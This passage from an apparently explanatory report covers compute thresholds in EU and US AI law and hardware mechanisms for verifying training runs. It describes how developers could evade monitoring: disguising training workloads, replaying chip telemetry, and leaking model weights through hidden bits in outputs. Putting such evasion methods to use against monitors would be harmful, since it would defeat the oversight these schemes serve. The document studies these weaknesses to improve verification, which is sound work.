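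Kyle O'Brien, the paper's second author, also led one of the two encouraging studies. This overlap isn't improper, since the people who know a problem best are usually the ones working on it. But it means that a list of open problems partly reflects what its authors plan to work on next, and funders should take that into account.

Unlike the other lists, the one by Ziosi and colleagues sorts problems by what is holding up a solution: scientists may not agree, AI companies' practices may conflict with established risk management, or everyone may agree on what to do without doing it properly. More experiments will help with disagreement among scientists, but they won't do much about a company that neglects an accepted procedure, because a regulator or a customer has more influence over the company than a university does.

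### What the authors leave out

A paper with many authors can also hide disagreement by leaving out the disputed question, which probably matters more than the endorsement rule. The most divisive issue about open-weight models is whether developers should release the weights of very capable ones at all. Casper and colleagues describe the benefits and dangers of release, but exclude governance strategies from the paper's scope, along with acceptable use policies, identity checks on customers and incident reporting. They say these may still be crucial, but that they aimed to build up the technical science. Bucknall made a similar point in a July 2024 talk on the paper by Reuel and colleagues, saying that his team saw technical work as "strictly in service of" political and other solutions.

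The reply is fair but incomplete. A paper can't cover everything, and people who disagree about releasing weights can still agree that someone should find out how to make a released model harder to misuse. But policymakers may read a long list of technical tasks and conclude that the experts think release is acceptable once the tasks are done, although the 22 authors have not agreed on that.

Disagreement about evidence is easier to find. Casper and colleagues report studies both for and against data filtering, and Ziosi and colleagues make the lack of scientific consensus one of their categories. They also repeat the rule that authorship does not necessarily mean endorsing the whole paper.

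The four papers share authors, so a reader should not count a warning that appears in several of them as several independent judgements. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, co-wrote all four. Four of the 19 authors on the unlearning paper had also worked on the 2024 catalogue, and four of the 19 later wrote about open-weight models.

Some groups are largely missing from the author lists. The papers on unlearning and open-weight models include staff of the British and Singaporean AI institutes, which research and test AI but do not enforce general AI laws. The paper on open-weight models has no authors from the companies behind the best-known ones, even though those companies know what they filtered and why. Neither paper has an author at an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or China. The risk management paper does include Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

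Ziosi and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They call their list illustrative rather than exhaustive, and leave solutions to people who know the particular situation. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe them, which is useful for funders who might otherwise take a short section as good news. These points don't quite answer the complaint about authorship, because people who join only to find solutions have had no say in which problems made the list.

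## How is training compute counted, and what does the count tell a regulator?

Laws in Europe and the United States now place duties on AI developers according to how much compute they used to train a model. Developers usually estimate the number of operations rather than counting them, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

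When a language model processes a token, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. This process, called the forward pass, ends in a prediction.

In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the weights. It multiplies the error by the number that came in, which shows how far to shift the weight, and adds the result to a total for the current batch of text. It also multiplies the error by the weight itself and adds up the results, which gives the error for the layer before. These steps take four more operations per weight, so the two passes take six. The correction itself costs little, because the computer makes it once per batch and a batch can contain millions of tokens. For a model with P weights, or parameters, trained on D tokens, the total is therefore:

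C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" language models, in which every token passes through every weight. Many recent models are not dense. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵, and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with the larger, which is above it. The smaller count is the right one because unused weights add no computation, but someone who applied the formula without knowing the model's design would wrongly place it above the threshold.

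The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites, shows that this omission is safe when the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, is well above one-twelfth of the passage length. A footnote in the guidelines uses the total number of parameters instead of the width. Almost any model passes that test, because a billion parameters would be enough for passages of several billion tokens.

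This looks like a slip, and it is harmless for most models. But a developer who trained a model on very long documents and relied on the footnote would report too low a figure. A machine learning researcher would probably have caught the mistake, but a lawyer couldn't be expected to.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

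Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the necessary figures. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

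6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers:

16,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Dividing the first result by the second gives about 6 million seconds, or 69 days. This predicts how long the training should take, and someone with separate records of the chips and the dates can use it to check on the developer. If the cluster ran for 140 days, the developer would have to explain what the cluster did for the other 71.

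Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to get wrong. The guidelines call for the average "GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the type of chip most developers use), but engineers also use that phrase for the share of time a chip is doing any work, which is what common monitoring software reports. That share can be close to 100% while the arithmetic runs at 40% of peak speed. Using it in the formula would give 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama run, two and a half times the correct figure.

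The Commission lets providers choose any method of estimating training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A company that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but with a 30% error the true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵. A company that must notify the Commission has to give its estimate to two significant figures, which is more precise than the permitted error justifies.

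### The legal thresholds

The last column of this table shows how long the cluster in the example would take to reach each threshold.

| Rule | Compute above | Further test | Main duties | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 4.4 hours |
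| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 18 days |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 183 days |
| New York, frontier model (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Published safety protocols | 183 days |

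The Llama run stopped after about 69 days' worth of computing, so it crosses both European thresholds and neither American one.

The lower European figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it, while a smaller model can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission proposed 10²² FLOP in spring 2025 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025) and raised it tenfold in July, explaining that its examples below 10²³ were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. The change spares many universities duties written for companies.

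The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Notification can be due before training ends, since companies reserve their chips well in advance. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on having added good safeguards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

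These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not postpone these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines the compute threshold with a revenue test, and most of its requirements apply only to developers that meet both (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but it also exempts a start-up with billions in investment and few sales from most of the duties, even if the start-up trains the largest model in the world.

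New York has moved towards the same design. Its RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue figure. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

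### What belongs in the count

The worked example covers a single large training run, but developers now do much more to a model, and each extra step raises a question about what to count.

A developer's own fine-tuning counts toward training compute in both Europe and California. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" in California's total. The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so a model could cross the compute threshold after its release.

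Regulators face a harder decision when another company modifies the model. In the EU, that company normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 23 more days on the same 16,000 chips. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. California nearly adopted a similar rule in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill as covering fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

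The Commission admits that few modifications at present use a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative test because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. This is a sensible way to count compute, but it has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. Barez and colleagues warned that a small amount of further training can undo unlearning, and that amount would fall far below the limit.

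**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model generated. If that text is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it for the 10²⁵ test, including the compute for text the developer discarded. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, but the total can still be large. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the best trillion. The training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and generating the text takes 8.1 × 10²⁴, about 170 times as much.

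If the developer published the generated text, none of the compute used to generate it would count. The Commission excludes this compute because nobody can reliably separate published synthetic text from everything else on the web. But the small model would be equally capable in either case. For the 10²³ test, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the weights and excludes all data generation.

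In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission leaves the compute that trained the larger model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example, out of the small model's count. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes New York's original law, which, by contrast, also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Such a model could fall far below 10²⁶ operations and still be covered, as long as its own compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment deleted the clause on distilled models.

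Counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model would bring a great many small models under these laws, including some whose developers could not know how much compute the original used. If that compute is excluded, a capable model can inherit most of its ability from training that is never counted toward it. The deletion in New York brought the state into line with California, but it removed the only provision in these laws that directly addressed this inherited ability.

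In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model to produce more attempts like the best ones. The formula 6 × P × D omits much of this computation because it covers only the tokens the model trains on. If a model trains on one in ten of the tokens it generates, each token it trains on requires about 26 operations per parameter, with 20 for generating ten tokens and six for training on one. The formula would count only the six, which is less than a quarter of the total.

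California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The European guidelines do not specifically mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but their general rule of counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities and their treatment of discarded synthetic data both suggest that the attempts count. The guidelines exclude the training of the separate model that scores the attempts. Counting from the hardware avoids the formula's problem if the developer includes the chips that generate the attempts and allows for their utilisation, which is often lower than in ordinary training.

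None of the three laws' thresholds includes the compute used to run a model, except where the output goes back into training. Many current models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens for a hard problem uses about 20 times as much compute as one that writes 500, and may solve problems that the other can't, but its training total stays the same. The omission follows from the AI Act's wording, which refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". This compute would also be hard to count, because the amount depends on what each customer asks and is willing to pay for.

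### Why regulators use compute anyway

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises why the approach is attractive. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also restrict who gets advanced chips and quantify the amount of computing. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them almost for free.

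In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter, to find the models that deserve notification and closer examination. Compute suits this purpose because it tends to rise with capability and is easy to estimate before the model is finished. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Testing a model's capabilities would be more direct, but a regulator still needs a way to choose which models to test.

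The Commission similarly uses compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that companies can easily estimate. Its examples show why the number of parameters alone would not be enough. One model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train because it used 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP because it used 3.3 trillion.

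Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Newer models often outperform older ones many times their size. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computing when the model is used can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends updating them as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

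Both sides agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding whom a regulator should examine first, and about how long any particular threshold will remain useful.

### What later models showed

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence for Hooker's argument. It appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B, took less than a tenth of the training compute by the formula above, and did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Yet under the European rules, Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to pose a systemic risk and DeepSeek-V3 is not, unless the Commission designates it. The compute figures come from the developers and leave out failed experiments, but neither fact explains so large a gap, and the guidelines exclude failed experiments anyway.

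Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning, which at that point improved models with less compute than a larger initial run. OpenAI published neither total. If the estimate is right, compute no longer ranks even one company's models in order of ability. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still have picked out both models, because both were probably far above it and a filter doesn't have to rank the models it picks out.

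Research on efficiency also gives some support for thresholds. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual innovations on small models, they could account for only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had therefore been much slower than people assumed. If that pattern continues, the developers with the most compute will also gain the most from new algorithms, so a regulator would be right to focus on them.

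There is less evidence for 2026 because the leading American companies do not publish the training compute of their best models. The public can see that a model is better than the last one but can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute. Regulators may know more, since the Commission receives the notifications.

### Should the numbers go up or down?

Ansari, citing Sastry and colleagues, reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier. Ansari also cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

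Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, and the Commission says it does not have a fixed level in mind. A static threshold produces a growing number of notifications from companies whose models are no longer exceptional. These companies can contest the presumption that their models have high-impact capabilities, so the mistake creates some paperwork for them and takes some of the Commission's staff time.

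A threshold meant to prevent a particular harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, would instead have to fall over time as training becomes more efficient. A model that can give such help remains dangerous however many better models exist, and later developers will need less compute to build one like it. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long. California's legislature seems to have recognised this, since the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future.

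The EU can respond faster than California. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new act of the full legislature, though the threshold is still 10²⁵. In California, the Department of Technology may advise on redefining which developers the law covers, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the legislature would have to make the change.

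Even a well-chosen threshold depends on honest reporting. Ansari notes that the EU and the now-rescinded US executive order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its technical governance papers, Robi Rahman found that developers could exceed every existing threshold by spreading training over many small sites, at a high but not prohibitive cost. A company that wants to sell its model openly in Europe has little reason to do this, because the model's abilities would soon attract attention and the Commission could designate it anyway. The finding matters more when a developer never intends to release its model, or when a government has promised other governments not to train one.

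## Can chips and data centres prove what they were used for?

Suppose two governments agree that neither will allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the other's approval. An inspector who visits a data centre sees the same chips and electricity bill whether or not the operator is complying. The training code, data and weights would show which is the case, but they are the developer's most valuable secrets, and no company will show them to an inspector from a rival country. Any records the developer produces could be false, and the developer has reason to fear monitoring equipment that someone else designed.

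In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit, then at Harvard University, set out a scheme for this situation that much of the later work builds on. Shavit assumed that the developer would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, so the scheme has to make discovery likely but doesn't have to make cheating impossible.

### Shavit's scheme

The scheme has four steps, and each depends on something that may not hold.

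1. The chip logs snapshots of the weights. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, firmware (the basic software built into a chip) briefly freezes the chip and copies its share of the model to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact data can produce, and keeps the hash where the developer can't change it. This assumes that the chip runs only approved firmware, and that the firmware can find the weights in memory. It also has to tell AI training from other work, such as climate simulation. Shavit had no reliable way to do that, and proposed exempting some chips until somebody found one.
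2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at regular intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of these at first. This assumes that the developer can't write a false transcript that leads to the same weights. That is plausible, because even one chip's share contains millions or billions of numbers, but nobody has proved it.
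3. The verifier re-runs samples. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data as far as the next, and compare the result with the developer's copy. This happens on a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, so the developer can load the real data and the inspector learns only whether the tests passed. Both sides have to trust that cluster. They also have to allow small differences, because hardware noise makes repeated training runs drift apart, and a cheater might hide something within the tolerance.
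4. Inspectors examine a random selection of chips. They check the serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. This assumes a complete register of who owns which chips. Shavit thought one was feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.

The second assumption is the weakest. Shavit borrowed the re-running method from "proof of learning", a technique for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already faked such proofs. His version faces a stronger opponent, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a fake than on the training itself.

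Shavit suggests two defences. Every run could start from random weights generated by a known procedure, which would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. The developer could also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the chip will later record. But hashing the data in advance is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. This gap matters more now than when Shavit described it in 2023, because developers rely far more on reinforcement learning.

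### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a transcript has N segments and exactly one is false. If the verifier re-runs n of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching it is:

P = n / N

If a larger share p of the segments is false, and N is large, the chance is approximately:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This table gives the chances for a run with 1,000 segments, assuming that the verifier always recognises a false segment on re-running it.

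| Segments re-run | 1 false | 10 false | 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |

Sampling is very good at catching widespread cheating but bad at catching a single false segment. To have a 90% chance of catching one false segment, the verifier would have to re-run 900 of the 1,000 segments, which is almost the whole training run. One may be enough for a cheater, because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint. A developer could do some forbidden training between two checkpoints and describe every other segment honestly.

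The verifier can improve its odds by choosing suspicious segments instead of random ones. The original proof-of-learning method had a rule of thumb for this, though attackers later found a way around it. A verifier can also keep some tests secret, since the developer has to hand over the hashes before learning what the verifier will check. Shavit compares this with the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites and does not disclose all its methods.

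Inspectors who choose chips have better odds, because a large run leaves evidence on many of them. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 314 H100 chips at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and roughly 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections are enough. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the legal limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. An authority that wants to catch smaller violations can use half the limit in its calculations.

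Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. That would require 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed.

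Other mechanisms answer narrower questions than Shavit's scheme, and some of them are much closer to use:

| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known place | What the chip is doing |
| Workload classification | The chip is probably training a model | Which model, on what data |
| Network recording | The record of data entering and leaving is complete | What happened inside without leaving a trace in the traffic |
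| Exact re-running | A declared output came from the declared model and set-up | Whether the operator also ran something undeclared |

### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check can confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply doesn't prove that somebody has smuggled it elsewhere, because a busy network can also cause a delay. A thief who extracted the key could answer from a different machine.

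Ansari rates the software version of this as feasible in the near term. He relies on a report by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key. A version with strong protection against physical tampering still needs research.

In the United States, interest in location checks comes mainly from export control. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the idea. Neither the bill as introduced nor the plan bound chipmakers. Location checks suit this narrow aim because export rules concern where a chip is, while checking compliance with a treaty on training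 would also require knowing how its owner uses it.

### Recognising training from power and memory use

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because of the backward pass, and the extra work shows in a chip's use of power and memory. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, he found no systematic test of whether a classifier could still tell training from inference when someone deliberately disguised the workload, but two groups have since published such tests.

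Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. They presented the work at the second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, part of the machine learning conference ICML. Their data cover about 117 chip-hours on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and include training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier, a random forest of 400 decision trees, told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work.

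A 3% false alarm rate is a problem in a data centre that does almost no training, because nearly every alarm there would be false. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. It caught 92.2% of disguised training on average when it had never seen that type of disguise. The figure fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the cheater had studied how the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, but the largest machine tested had only eight.

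The readings are the weak point because they pass through software that the chip's owner controls, and the owner could replay old readings from an innocent job. The results therefore apply fairly directly to a cloud company monitoring its customers. A government monitoring the cloud company could rely on them only with tamper-resistant reporting, which Rahman and Tajdari say chipmakers would have to add.

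In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified a chip's workload from its electric current, without relying on the owner's software. They clamped a current probe, which an inspector could own, around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Across 17 language models and 25 other workloads, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights.

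Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, each time training the detector on three and testing it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the other, which mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for a short dip in power raised that figure to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detector would catch new disguises.

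The four disguises also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. At the upper end, a run would take more than three times as long. That delay may deter a company racing its competitors more than the detector does.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes another approach, which is to give the chip test tasks and time its answers. In one task, the chip must hash data at a speed that is possible only if the data sits in its own memory. Delays can show that a chip is busy with something else, but they don't identify what.

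Even a perfect classifier could undercount training compute in reinforcement learning. A developer can use some chips only to generate the model's attempts at a task, and send the best attempts to other chips for training. A classifier would correctly label the first group's work as inference, but the EU and California appear to count that work towards the training total.

### Recording what enters and leaves

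A developer who secretly trains a model usually wants to move it out of the data centre, or at least use it from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording all the data that crosses the data centre's boundary. A gateway on every external cable would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data. The developer would hand it over inside a secure facility, where both sides could check that the declared work produced it.

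Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters divide the light in the cables, so the developer can see everything the verifier receives, and the verifier can see whether anyone has altered the hashes. Some fields in network traffic must contain random numbers, and whoever picked them could use them to send out a hidden message. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule, since the developer could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them.

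Nobody has built the gateway yet, so it has no measured error rate. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing network equipment that does similar jobs at full speed, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

They did estimate how much a cheater could still get out. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. The AI model's own answers are a far bigger leak. Re-running an answer on other hardware can give slightly different results, and if the verifier tolerates this, a cheater can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. That sounds negligible, but a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak:

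200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a cheater could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the cheater controls every answer. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the cables, so guards would have to watch for radio transmitters, signals in the power line and people carrying hard drives.

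### Re-running inference exactly

The verifier could close the leak through the answers by reproducing every answer bit for bit, but many researchers have doubted that this is practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls bitwise reproducibility "rarely achievable in practice" and compares outputs statistically instead.

The difficulty comes from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add up huge numbers of products in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

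*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that this variation is mostly not random. Repeated runs with the same model of chip, the same software and the same batch of requests gave identical results, except for a few compressed models whose software lets parallel additions finish in any order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on the main parts of a small language model, it exactly matched the results of Nvidia's A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips, including 71 million intermediate values in one test.

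The operator has to record the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Rounding can then serve as evidence, because adding an undeclared request to a batch usually changes the rounding of the other answers, though Cankaya found that some batch sizes gave the same results.

The checking is cheap because the number of samples depends on the share of false records and not on their total number. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random samples catch at least one with a probability of:

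1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do this continuously, however large the operator is. A single false record among billions would still go undetected, for the same reason that a single false training segment does.

His results cover only Nvidia chips and only inference. Training involves more additions that can finish in any order, although developers can choose software that fixes the order. So exact re-running does not yet solve the problem in the third step of Shavit's scheme, where the verifier has to accept approximate matches because of hardware noise.

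The verifier also needs the weights, so a trusted facility is still required. Cryptography can remove that requirement, but it is very slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single inference with a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, including its proof. Anyone could then check the proof in 46 seconds without seeing the weights. The proof covered only five of the computation's 163 chunks, so if the verifier chose those five at random, it would have about a 3% chance of catching a single false chunk.

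Some people already assume that re-running workloads will work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chip operators to declare their workloads and let a treaty body re-run them. This is realistic for inference on known chips, but much less so for training.

### What is ready to use

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how soon anyone could use them. The ones available now are mostly administrative or depend on cooperation. They include cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls, and workload classification when users aren't disguising their workloads. Location checks in software, chip registers and identity checks on cloud customers could follow soon. Transcripts like Shavit's, tamper-resistant counters of operations and off-switches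 built into chips need research and development. A system requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034. The plan also depends on a few companies still making nearly all advanced chips then, since governments would otherwise have nobody to impose the requirement on.

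*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AIGI, offers a way to avoid some of that wait. Its 27 authors include Trager, Reuel and Bucknall. Cankaya and colleagues credit it with introducing "digital perimeters", which record hashes of a cluster's traffic, and their gateway builds on this idea. Ansari's taxonomy has no separate entry for such devices. By his criteria, a design without a working prototype still needs research and development. But unlike an on-chip counter, which has to wait for new chips, a gateway or a clamp on a power cable could be added to an existing data centre.

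Universities have produced most of the frameworks, including Shavit's at Harvard, Ansari's at Chester and the Oxford report. Independent institutes have led most of the 2026 experiments. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, while Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. Gargiulo and Kulp gave affiliations outside universities. The network paper has authors from a new Oxford hardware laboratory, RWTH Aachen University, the non-profit SaferAI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Cankaya published the work on exact re-running from MIRI.

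MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and a halt is much easier to argue for if governments can verify it. That is a reason to read its more optimistic conclusions with care, such as Rahman and Tajdari's claim that defenders have a structural advantage. Rahman and Tajdari have rightly published their code and invited others to defeat the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp used different equipment, and their results support the basic finding that training is recognisable.

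### Tampering, privacy, cost and old chips

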